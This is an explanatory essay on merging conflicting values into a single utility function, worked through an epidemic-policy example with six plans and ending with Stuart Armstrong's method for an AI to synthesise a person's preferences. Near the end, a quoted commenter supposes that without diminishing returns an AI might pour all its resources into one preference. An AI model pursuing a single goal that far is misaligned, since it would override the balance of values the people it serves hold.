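# Combining plural and conflicting human values in one utility function: common scales, weights and weights that change

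## The task, the terms and an example

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better or preferred options. Economists use utility functions to describe what people choose, decision analysts use them to compare options such as airport sites, and moral philosophers use them to rank outcomes. A value is a consideration by which people judge options, such as lives saved or freedom of movement. When a choice involves more than one value, each may rank the options clearly, but the rankings may disagree. Combining the values in one utility function means finding a formula that takes an option's score on each value and returns a single number for the option.

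Reducing conflicting preferences to one number is only one of the five common responses that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists. People also treat every conflict as a tie, which lets a small disadvantage in one respect cancel a large advantage in another. They take a majority vote among the considerations, which makes sense only if all of them count equally. They revise one of the preferences to reduce the conflict. Very often they weigh the considerations by intuition, which leaves them no good way to make sure that their decisions are consistent with each other. A formula is appealing here because the same scores always give the same answer, and anyone who dislikes the answer can look for the step that produced it.

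### What the numbers record

Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and assumed that people preferred whatever pleased them more. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure. Economists now start with preferences and use a utility function to represent them numerically, so the function can contain only as much information as the preferences supply.

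At a minimum, a utility function ranks the options. On an ordinal scale, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 900, 2 and 1, since both put the options in the same order. Most methods of combining values also need the relative size of the gaps between options. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, derives the gaps from strength of preference. On a hot day, a thirsty person may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to no iced drink, so the first gap should be small and the second large. The other usual method uses gambles. If someone is indifferent between a middling option for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst, the middling option's utility should be halfway between theirs.

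Either method can yield an interval scale, a scale on which ratios of differences mean something but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the classification its standard form, with temperature as his example. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings convert into each other by an equation of the form x′ = ax + b, and neither scale is more correct than the other. The same holds for utility. Replace u by au + b, with a above 0, and compare the gap between options x and y with the gap between z and t:

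[(au(x) + b) − (au(y) + b)] / [(au(z) + b) − (au(t) + b)] = [u(x) − u(y)] / [u(z) − u(t)]

Subtracting one number from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. On an interval scale, u and au + b therefore carry the same information, but the ratios of their readings can differ. As Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) point out in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same two temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44. Ratios of readings are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and leaves only the unit open. Lengths and counts, such as a count of lives, are measured on ratio scales.

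Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a general test: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling. For example, the statement that the highest temperatures of two days add up to more than the highest temperature of a third fails the test. It is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, because 1 + 2 exceeds 2, but false if the zero is moved up by one degree and the readings become 0, 1 and 1. The statement that January was on average warmer than February passes, even though averaging involves addition, because moving the zero shifts both averages equally. Addition on an interval scale is therefore sometimes harmless, depending on the whole comparison.

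### Six plans for an epidemic

Suppose that a health authority must choose one of six plans for an epidemic, and that it values freedom of movement and saving lives. A plan scores 1 on freedom of movement if it lets people move about freely and 0 if it confines them. Its score on saving lives is the number of lives it will save. The table's last two columns show the sum of each plan's scores, first with freedom of movement scored as 0 or 1, then with it scored as 0 or 1,000.

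| Plan | Freedom of movement | Lives saved | Sum, freedom at 0 or 1 | Sum, freedom at 0 or 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 31 | 1,030 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1,020 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| E | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Adding the raw scores puts D first, by 100 to A's 31. If free movement scores 1,000 instead of 1, A comes first, by 1,030 to D's 100, and even C, which saves nobody, finishes far ahead of D. The plans themselves have not changed. A two-level score records only that free movement is better than confinement, and 1,000 and 0 record that as well as 1 and 0 do. Counting lives in thousands, with freedom still scored 1 or 0, also puts A ahead of D, by 1.03 to 0.1.

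Both sums are also cases of domination, in which one value decides nearly every choice regardless of the others. In the first, lives saved settle every comparison except that between B and F, which tie on lives. In the second, freedom of movement settles every comparison between plans that differ on it. If free movement scores k, A beats D when k + 30 exceeds 100, so their ranking reverses at k = 70. A score of 1 treats the whole population's freedom of movement as worth one life, and a score of 1,000 treats it as worth a thousand. The authority chose neither of these values, which came from the notation used to record free movement.

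The fault is a general one. Where a statement involves several scales, Roberts and colleagues require that its truth survive when each scale changes independently of the rest. Suppose that x beats y on the sum of two scores, so that u₁(x) + u₂(x) > u₁(y) + u₂(y). Rescale the first score by a₁ and the second by a₂, and shift the zeros at will. The shifts appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

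a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] > a₂[u₂(y) − u₂(x)]

If x is better on both values, this holds for any positive a₁ and a₂. If x is better on the first and worse on the second, whether it holds depends on the ratio of a₁ to a₂, which is arbitrary. Raw sums are therefore reliable only when one option is better on both values, and then no sum is needed to rank them. A true zero does not solve the problem, as the count of lives has already shown. Weight and height both have one, but Suppes and Zinnes still find no meaning in the claim that everyone's weight and height add up to the same constant. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, applies the same standard to environmental indices, requiring that the order in which an index ranks situations not depend on the units of its variables.

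Part of the ranking needs no common unit. The Pareto condition requires that if every value ranks one option at least as high as another, and at least one value ranks it higher, the overall ranking puts it higher. Plan A leaves people as free as plans B and C do and saves more lives, so it ranks above both. Plan D ranks above E and F for the same reason. Only A or D can therefore come first, but the other four plans will matter later because several ways of fixing a common unit depend on the whole list of options.

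### The general formula

The remedy is to make the choice of zero and unit explicit. For an option x,

U(x) = Σ wᵢ · (uᵢ(x) − bᵢ) / sᵢ

Here uᵢ(x) is the score of x on value i, bᵢ is a baseline, sᵢ is a scale, wᵢ is a weight, and Σ means summing the results over all the values. This is the weighted sum that Morton gives as the standard additive value function, with the adjustments for baseline and scale written out. Raw addition is the special case in which every baseline is 0 and every scale and weight is 1.

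The scale s does most of the repair. Suppose that the analyst computes it from the scores themselves, say as the gap between the best and the worst option, and takes the worst option as the baseline. If someone now rewrites u as au + c, the baseline becomes ab + c and the scale becomes as, so that

(au + c − (ab + c)) / (as) = (u − b) / s

and the rewriting has no effect. With freedom of movement at 0 or 1, plan A gets 1/1 = 1. With freedom at 0 or 1,000 it gets 1,000/1,000 = 1. Rescaling scores in this way, so that different values share a unit, is normalisation. The best-to-worst gap is only one candidate for s, and the candidates can lead to different choices.

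The weight w is the multiplier that a value gets after normalisation, and it has no meaning apart from the scale. Subtract the formula for y from the formula for x:

U(x) − U(y) = Σ (wᵢ / sᵢ) · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

Only the ratio of weight to scale affects the result, so a weight of 2 with a scale of 100 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a scale of 50. An official who says that freedom matters three times as much as lives has not yet fixed the trade-off, because she has not said how many lives she is comparing with the step from confinement to free movement. The British Treasury guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* handles this through "swing weighting", in which a criterion's weight depends on both its importance and the gap between the best and worst options on it. If all six plans saved between 98 and 100 lives, lives saved would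 deserve little weight in choosing among them, however much lives matter in general.

The baseline b drops out of the last equation. When the authority picks one plan from a fixed list, moving the baseline adds the same amount to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. The baseline matters when the authority can pick several measures together. Suppose one measure saves 30 lives and a pair of others save 20 each. With the baseline at 0, the pair wins by 40 to 30. With the baseline at 25 lives, the single measure wins, because it scores 5 while the pair scores −5 − 5 = −10. As with the sum of two temperatures, the result depends on where zero is set. Morton warns that without a proper baseline, the results of such models change with seemingly arbitrary features of the set-up, and recommends including "do nothing" as an option to measure from.

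### Plural, conflicting, incommensurable, contradictory

Writers on the subject use several words for the ways in which values can give trouble, and the words are not interchangeable.

Values are plural when there is more than one of them, which alone creates no difficulty. If the authority had only plans A, B and F, it would still have two values, but they would never rank two plans in opposite orders. A and B are equal on freedom of movement and better than F, while A saves more lives than B and F, which save equally many. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a construction that ranks one option above another whenever it is better on at least one value. This puts A first, B second and F third, and it needs no weights.

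Two values conflict when one ranks x above y and the other ranks y above x, as happens with A and D. Conflict depends on the available options as much as on the values, and even a perfectly consistent person faces it daily.

Values are incommensurable when they share no common measure. This is a much stronger claim than saying that they conflict, since many conflicting things, such as the price and size of a house, can easily be traded off against each other. In a typical example of incommensurability, a person cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and further thought might not help her. Options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. It has long been disputed whether any values are incommensurable or any options incomparable, and much of the case against a single utility function depends on the claim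 that some are.

Contradictory judgments are a different problem from conflicting values, because the contradiction is between a person's overall verdicts. Suppose an official prefers C to D, on the principle that the state should never confine people. She prefers D to A, because 70 extra lives are too many to give up. And she prefers A to C, because A saves 30 people without reducing freedom. Each verdict is reasonable in some respect, but a utility function that represented all three would need u(C) > u(D) > u(A) > u(C), which no numbers can satisfy. Morton makes the same point with a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea. Someone with conflicting values needs a way to combine them, but someone with contradictory judgments must first repair them, because no utility function can represent an incoherent ranking.

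### One form, three problems

The formula is the same whether the index i ranges over one person's values, the members of a population, or rival moral theories among which someone is undecided.

| Problem | What i counts | The score uᵢ(x) | The weight wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's several values | Values | How well x does on value i | The importance of the value, relative to the scale |
| Many people's preferences | People | The utility of x to person i | How much say the person gets |
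| Rival moral theories | Theories | The choice-worthiness of x according to theory i | Degree of belief in the theory |

Choice-worthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to one moral theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call the second and third problems "formally analogous". In both, the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Alice's utility function records how much she prefers coffee to tea, and Bob's records how much he prefers beer to vodka, but the two functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. Moral theories raise the same problem. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total wellbeing would double, so total utilitarianism requires the policy, while average utilitarianism forbids it.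 To weigh the two verdicts, one must know whether refusing the policy is more wrong under total utilitarianism than adopting it is under average utilitarianism, and neither theory contains the answer. In a footnote, the three philosophers "more speculatively" extend the analogy to the first problem, using the example of a government choosing among development programmes that improve people's wellbeing and damage the environment.

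Once each person's values have been combined, the resulting functions can also need combining across people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong starts from a single function for each person and describes an obvious next step, which is to weight each function by some measure of intensity, add them up and maximise the sum. He then gives arguments against this, including that a lot of people's preferences concern how other people behave.

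Problems with the same form may still need different answers. One person can at least consult her own willingness to trade one value for another, but nobody can do the same for a trade-off between Alice and Bob. Fairness may also matter differently in these cases. People can claim equal treatment from each other, whereas Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors report the objection that one cannot be unfair to a theory. A normalisation that is right for citizens because it treats them as equals would then need a different defence when applied to theories, or to freedom and lives.

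### The steps in order

Practical manuals agree on much the same sequence of steps. Morton lists nine, from the aims of the analysis through options, criteria, scores and weights to an overall ranking and a check on how sensitive that ranking is. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British public decisions, follows similar steps. It uses evidence and subject experts to establish how each option performs, but takes the preferences from a separate group of "decision stakeholders". In the epidemic case, epidemiologists may estimate that plan D saves 100 lives, but their expertise gives them no special authority over what free movement is worth.

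A manual can usually presume that the values share a scale and that the judgments cohere. Without those presumptions the sequence is longer.

1. List the options and the values, and score each option on each value.
2. Decide whether the values can share one scale, and for which choices.
3. Find the contradictory judgments and make them usable.
4. Choose the combining rule, which may be a weighted sum, a product, a minimum or something else.
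5. Put the scores on a common scale by fixing each baseline and each unit.
6. Set the weights, and settle what they stand for if the scores belong to different people or to rival moral theories.
7. Decide whether the weights may change over time, and by what rule, so that choices stay consistent and no value takes over.
8. Test the finished function on cases where the right answer is fairly clear, and be ready to refuse it.

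## Deciding whether the values can share one scale

A single utility function can represent only a ranking with a certain structure. For options that include gambles, the standard account of that structure is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As stated in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), the theorem is that the expected value of some function ranks all the gambles as the person does if and only if the person's preferences satisfy four conditions. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

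- **Completeness.** For any X and Y, X is at least as good as Y or Y is at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, which in turn is at least as good as Z, then X is also at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If X is better than Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z is better than pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z is and for any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

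When every option is certain, independence is not needed, and for a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough. In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean builds the function by taking the options one at a time and giving each a number that fits its place among those already numbered. Such a number always exists because there is another number between any two.

The official who prefers plan C to D, D to A and A to C has intransitive preferences. A money-pump argument aims to show that such preferences are irrational because they would lead her into a loss she could have avoided. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. Let A− be a plan like A that saves 29 lives instead of 30, and suppose that she still prefers A− to C. She holds A and is first offered A− in exchange. If she declines, she can swap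 A for C, and if she declines again, she can swap A for D. She would accept the last offer because she prefers D to A. She foresees this, so she would accept C at the second offer because she prefers it to D. Her first choice is therefore effectively between A− and C, and she takes A−. This plan saves one life fewer than A, which she could have kept by declining every offer.

Independence can fail when people care about how a result comes about. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, and a doctor slightly prefers giving it to Alice, whose chances of recovery are a little better than Bob's. Independence requires the doctor to prefer giving it to Alice over tossing a coin, since the toss only adds a 50% chance of the result the doctor likes less. A doctor who values fairness may still want to toss the coin. The usual fix is to describe the results more fully, so that Bob getting the dose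 through a fair draw and Bob getting it through favouritism count as different outcomes. Fairness can then be scored as another value. But splitting outcomes finely enough could explain away any inconsistency, so Gustafsson allows a distinction only where a rational person may care about the difference.

### The small-improvement argument

Completeness is harder to defend. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler as opponents of the idea that rationality requires it. The common defence is that people do choose in the end, but someone who has to choose between two options may pick arbitrarily, which does not show that she thinks them equally good.

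Slightly improving one of two options can show whether they are equally good or cannot be compared. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) traces this test to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and its influence in ethics to Joseph Raz. In the philosopher Ruth Chang's version, someone judges a career as a clarinettist neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. If the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars, the music career is better than it was, but it seems reasonable to deny that it is now better than the legal career. Had the original careers been equally good, any improvement in one would have made it better than the other. So the original careers were not equally good, even though neither was better.

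Suppose an official is comparing two plans. Plan A leaves people free and saves 30 lives, while plan D confines them and saves 100. She will not rank either above the other. Plan A+ is like A but saves 31 lives. She ranks A+ above A, but still not above D. No single utility function u can represent these judgments. If u(A) and u(D) were equal, u(A+) would be greater than u(D), and she would have to rank A+ above D. If u(A) and u(D) were different, she would have to rank one of those two plans above the other.

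Wentworth and Lorell make the same point in *Why Not Subagents?* using pizza toppings. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Scoring "no preference" as equal utility gives anchovy the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, which makes those two equal even though the person prefers pepperoni.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz took such cases at face value, as real incomparability. On this view, the options differ in several respects, and nothing favors one way of weighing those respects over another. Derek Parfit similarly described two ordeals, one longer and the other more intense, and saw no scale for weighing length against intensity.

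Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her Chaining Argument starts with Mozart and a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart. It then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, from this one up to Michelangelo. She argues that a slight difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even though neither seems more creative and they do not seem exactly equal.

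Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the old puzzle in which taking away one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although taking away enough does. Even if Chang is right, parity does not help anyone who wants a single utility function. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no pair can represent a fourth relation.

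John Broome thinks that "better" is vague. Imagine a series of confinement plans that save 30 lives, then 31, and so on up to 10,000. A is better than the first plan, many people would say that the last is better than A, and nobody can say which additional life makes a plan better than A. Broome argues that this vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if y is not better than x, and it is not clearly false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

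Dorr and his co-authors agree that these cases are vague, but reject the principle. Suppose workers are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet clear whether the crown is part of the statue. The old bronze, without the crown, is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not clearly false that the statue is heavier than the old bronze, so a parallel principle for "heavier" implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the old bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both conclusions could be true only if just part of the crown belonged to the statue, but certainly either all of it does or none of it does.

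Their own case for full comparability starts with how people use comparatives. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", people infer at once that Kyle's is better. If papers could be incomparable, this inference would be invalid, yet nobody stops to check whether they are. Another argument uses the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that is not good. It considers a series of music careers, each paying ten dollars more than the last, that at some point changes from careers that are not good to careers that are. Any legal career can be compared with at least one of the two music careers on either side of that point. If the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid music career. If it is not good, the higher-paid music career is better than it. So no legal career can be incomparable with both, although the reasons for calling careers incomparable are as strong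 there as anywhere else in the series. The same reasoning applies where careers become very good or extremely good, and each such boundary removes more of the supposed incomparability.

This argument depends on its principle about good things, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that start from it. Chang has also resisted the appeal to vagueness. People may simply decide whether to call a borderline man bald, but she thinks that a hard comparison leaves a real question open after any such decision. Dorr and colleagues answer that the point at which careers stop being good is plainly vague, and that it is puzzling in the same way. They also note that believers in incomparability rarely assert outright that neither option is better. They tend to write that there is no precise truth, or that one might claim as much, which is how people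 talk about vague cases.

The argument about inference seems to me the sort of evidence that bears on the word "better" more than on anyone's preferences.

Even if there were always a fact about which plan is better, the official would not necessarily have a complete set of preferences, and she still would not know whether free movement is worth 69 lives or 71. Whichever reading is right, she has no single exchange rate to enter in the formula.

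### Strict priorities

Other people refuse to trade one value against another because they put one strictly first. An official may rank plans by freedom of movement and consider lives saved only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, so she can compare any two plans, but it may not be continuous.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents such an ordering over two continuous quantities. Dean's proof is short. Suppose that freedom comes in every degree, so that its score f can be any real number, and consider plans that save either 1 or 2 lives. If a utility function u existed, then:

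1. For each degree f, u(f, 2) > u(f, 1), because lives break the tie. Each degree of freedom therefore has its own interval of numbers, from u(f, 1) to u(f, 2).
2. For any higher degree g, u(g, 1) > u(f, 2), because freedom comes first. The intervals therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each degree of freedom has a fraction that no other degree shares.
4. This is impossible. One can arrange all the fractions in a sequence, but no sequence contains all the real numbers, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

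The proof needs only two levels of the lower-ranked value. It works because the top-ranked value has too many degrees for each to have its own stretch of the number line. The ranking also reverses abruptly. A plan that saves 1 life beats a plan that saves 2 if it offers any extra freedom, however slight, but loses once the extra freedom reaches zero. Dean proves that a complete and transitive ranking without such jumps does have a utility function, even over continuous quantities.

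A strict priority for freedom is easy to represent on the list of six plans. No plan saves more than 100 lives, so free movement can be scored at 101. C, which saves nobody, then gets 101 and D gets 100. This score works only for this list, because a confinement plan that saved 200 lives would score higher than all the others.

The function fits even less well when the options include gambles. With freedom at 101, A scores 131, B scores 121 and D scores 100. A gamble that yields D with probability q and A otherwise is worth 131 − 31q, which exceeds B's 121 whenever q is below about 0.32. Maximising this function would therefore mean accepting nearly a one-in-three chance of confinement for the chance of 10 more lives. An official for whom freedom strictly comes first would accept no chance of confinement at all. Raising freedom's score to 1,000 lowers the limit to about 1 per cent, but no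 finite score lowers it to zero. Her preferences violate the continuity condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than D, some gamble between A and D is better than B.

*Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable ordering* proves that strict priority orderings have utility functions whose values lie in extensions of the real numbers. Such an extension can include a quantity that is above zero but smaller than every positive fraction. If a unit of freedom counts as one, a life can count as that quantity. The utility function then represents the ordering exactly, but lives saved still never outweigh any loss of freedom.

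### Several utility functions in place of one

If completeness fails and the other conditions hold, a set of utility functions can do the work of one. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single function can still respect every preference an incomplete ranking contains, but such a function also ranks the pairs that the person left unranked. A set avoids this. Call the set 𝒰. Then

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in 𝒰

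and x is better than y if, in addition, at least one function puts it higher. This is the Pareto condition again, with utility functions in place of values. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that incomplete preferences over gambles have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the other standard axioms and the possible results form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. They also prove that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.

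Suppose the official will say only that free movement is worth between 40 and 90 lives. Each number k in that range gives one utility function, u(x) = k × freedom + lives.

| Plan | Total at k = 40 | Total at k = 70 | Total at k = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The range includes 70, where the ranking of A and D reverses, so the set leaves them unranked. It still ranks more pairs than the Pareto condition did on the original two values. D now ranks above C, because even at 90 the freedom that C preserves does not make up for 100 lives. A now ranks above E, even though E saves more lives. Each total is linear in k, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to find every ranking that holds throughout it.

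The width of the range also explains why small improvements don't settle the ranking. A plan that preserves freedom ranks above D only if it saves at least 60 lives, and below D only if it saves 10 or fewer. Between those numbers, neither plan ranks above the other. This band is 50 lives wide, the same width as the official's range of 40 to 90, and moving from 30 lives to 31 stays inside it. If she narrows her range to between 60 and 65, D comes first even though she hasn't fixed an exact rate.

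*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests vector or interval utilities as ways for AI systems to model people's incomplete preferences. Intervals alone can lose information. A's total is 10 higher than B's at every k, but A's interval (70 to 120) overlaps B's (60 to 110), which might suggest that the two are unranked. The totals therefore have to be compared under each utility function separately.

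With a set of functions, a gamble can, oddly, rank above an option even when neither of its possible results does. A partial lockdown that leaves people half as free and saves 60 lives has a total that runs from 80 at k = 40 to 105 at k = 90. It is unranked against A, whose total runs from 70 to 120, and against D, whose total stays at 100. A coin toss between A and D has an expected total that runs from 85 to 110. This is 5 more than the partial lockdown's total at every k in the range, so the toss ranks higher under every function.

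*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a reason to doubt the standard approach. Under its axiom of Negative Dominance, one gamble can be preferred to another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and it recommends giving up Independence. An analyst who uses a set of functions for risky choices should therefore ask whether the official accepts verdicts like the one on the coin toss.

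### Can a trader exploit incomplete preferences?

Money-pump arguments, which are used against cycles in a ranking, might seem to rule out gaps as well. Suppose the authority holds A and can swap it for D, and can then swap D for A−, the plan that saves 29 lives. It does not rank D below A or A− below D, so it may accept both swaps. It then has A− when it could have kept A.

Unlike the pump against cyclic preferences, this one does not force the authority to end up with A−. The authority could keep A, or take D and stop. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and concedes that it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might end up having traded D for A. He still argues for completeness. He holds that knowingly ending up with A− is irrational, and that if a series of choices is irrational, then either one of the choices is irrational or the person's beliefs or preferences are. Neither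 choice here seems irrational on its own, so he concludes that the incomplete preferences are irrational.

Thornley replies that the authority can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down A, it would stay with D rather than accept A−. This policy never forces the authority to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. If the policy excluded A− as worse than A, and the remaining option was worse than A−, then by transitivity both options at the later stage would be worse than A. The authority would have foreseen this and kept A.

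Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether a rational choice may depend on past options. Gustafsson assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available. At the last offer those are D and A−, however the authority got there, and the policy treats them differently because A was once available. Thornley sees nothing irrational in that. A public authority that keeps written minutes can easily remember a rejected plan, and doing so looks sensible. Relying on that memory is harder when decisions pass between offices that keep no shared record.

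Wentworth and Lorell defend the opposing view, that avoiding such losses amounts to maximising a single utility function. They consider an agent that vetoes any trade that lowers any of its utility functions. This agent would refuse to swap A for D even if it could then swap D for A+, so it would miss a sure gain. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley grants that this rule fails, but points out that it is short-sighted and that other rules are possible.

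Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports Thornley with a general proof. Under his rule, the agent looks ahead, identifies the plans it finds acceptable, and chooses any of them that no other acceptable plan has previously beaten. He proves that an agent following this rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. A long history of choices might still fill in the ranking until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to choose either. For agents that meet choices they had not foreseen, he proves that the ranking does not fill in if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far it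 fills in. The risk of a money pump is therefore a reason for people with incomplete preferences to plan ahead and keep records, but they do not have to adopt one utility function.

### Telling a hard trade-off from a refused one

When an official will not rank two plans, an analyst should first ask whether the decision depends on how those two rank. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who knows that she prefers one of five objects to all the others does not need to rank the other four. In the epidemic case, only the comparison between A and D can affect which plan comes first.

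More information or thought might settle the official's answer. She may not know how long the confinement would last, and that figure may be all she needs. She may instead find that she could reasonably settle on 50 lives or on 80, in which case the analyst should record the range and not press her for a single number. Or she may be unable to compare the considerations at all, as in the encyclopedia's example of a choice between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances.

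Improving one of the plans helps to tell these cases apart. If saving one extra life makes her prefer A, she regarded A and D as equal or nearly so, and one function is enough. If one extra life doesn't change her judgment but thirty do, she is making a hard trade-off with an imprecise rate, and a set of functions is suitable. If no improvement the analyst can think of makes a difference, imprecision becomes a poor explanation. In *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, Andreou explores whether such cases might be stronger evidence of incomparability than the original ten-dollar case.

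The analyst also has to ask what "no number of lives would be enough" means. It may mean that A is better than any confinement plan, which is a strict priority and ranks every pair. The analyst can test this by asking whether she would accept a one-in-a-million chance of confinement to save a thousand people. If she would, freedom has a very high but finite value for her, and an ordinary weight can express it. If she would not, the value may still be finite, because refusing this gamble shows only that she puts free movement above about a billion lives. Finite weights are ruled out only if she would refuse any chance of confinement, however small. She may instead mean that she will not say which plan is better, however many lives are at stake, or that the authority has no right to make the exchange. In either case, asking her to name a larger number of lives does not address her objection,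 and any number the analyst enters for her will be the analyst's own.

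## Making one person's contradictory judgments usable

An official may be willing to trade freedom of movement against lives and still give answers that no utility function fits. The official in the earlier example prefers C to D, D to A, and A to C. Dropping any one of these judgments breaks the cycle, but each choice puts a different plan first. Dropping the first gives the order D, A, C, which implies that free movement is worth fewer than 70 lives. Dropping the second gives A, C, D, which implies that it is worth more than 100. Dropping the third gives C, D, A, which violates the Pareto condition. She must therefore drop either the first or the second, and which one depends on why she gave each answer.

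### Four causes

Some contradictions come from false beliefs. The official may prefer C to D because she thinks confinement would last two years, when the plan provides for three weeks. The analyst should give her the right figure, ask again and discard the old answer. Correcting a belief can also unsettle related values. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 proposed a method for merging one person's preferences, imagines a religious fundamentalist whose idea of heaven would make everyone there miserable. Pointing this out would not convince him, and whatever did convince him might also undo much of the rest of his outlook.

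Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. In the experiments in *Moral preference reversals* (2024), changing the response task could fully reverse moral judgments, even within the same person. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that participants were more sensitive to moral norms when judging whether an act was acceptable than when saying whether they would do it. They leaned more towards inaction in the second case. An analyst can vary the question and keep the judgments that stay the same. If they change, she can choose the question closest to the decision, or record a range of trade-offs and use a set of utility functions.

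An official who preferred D in March and prefers A in June may have changed her mind. The analyst then needs to know which date the function is for. Armstrong's method covers a short period around a single moment. If the period is very short, the method picks up passing urges, while a longer one gives her preferences time to drift or be manipulated.

If her answers still form a cycle after the analyst has corrected any factual errors, varied the wording and asked again a month later, the cycle probably comes from a real conflict between her values, and deleting one of them would misrepresent her.

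### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong designed his method for an AI system that would work out what a person wants and then act on it. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the AI doing most of the inference while people supply the right assumptions. Behaviour alone is not enough to infer what someone wants, because a person who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

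Armstrong therefore starts with what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference belongs to a person's mental model and compares two or a few situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)." Its intensity becomes its weight. Nobody has all these preferences in mind at once, so the system asks short hypothetical questions or predicts the answers. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create the preferences it is supposed to discover. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply.

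The next step groups similar preferences and extends each group to all situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft, but it would still cover only that concern. Armstrong first wrote that standard machine learning should be able to do this grouping and extending. A commenter replied that he valued positive conscious experience but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and did not see how machine learning could settle the question. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to the task, and assigned the problem to an earlier part of the method, which links a person's concepts to the world.

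The system then normalises the extended preferences and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong tends to set each preference's unit by the gap between the best and worst outcomes the person could bring about. Whether compromises "appear naturally from the weighted sum", as he expects, depends on how the scores rise as more resources go to each preference. Suppose someone divides a budget between two concerns with weights 2 and 1. If satisfaction rises in proportion to spending, the sum is highest when the first concern gets everything, but if it rises with the square root of spending, the best split is 80 to 20. One commenter said that without such diminishing returns, an AI might devote all its resources to a single preference.

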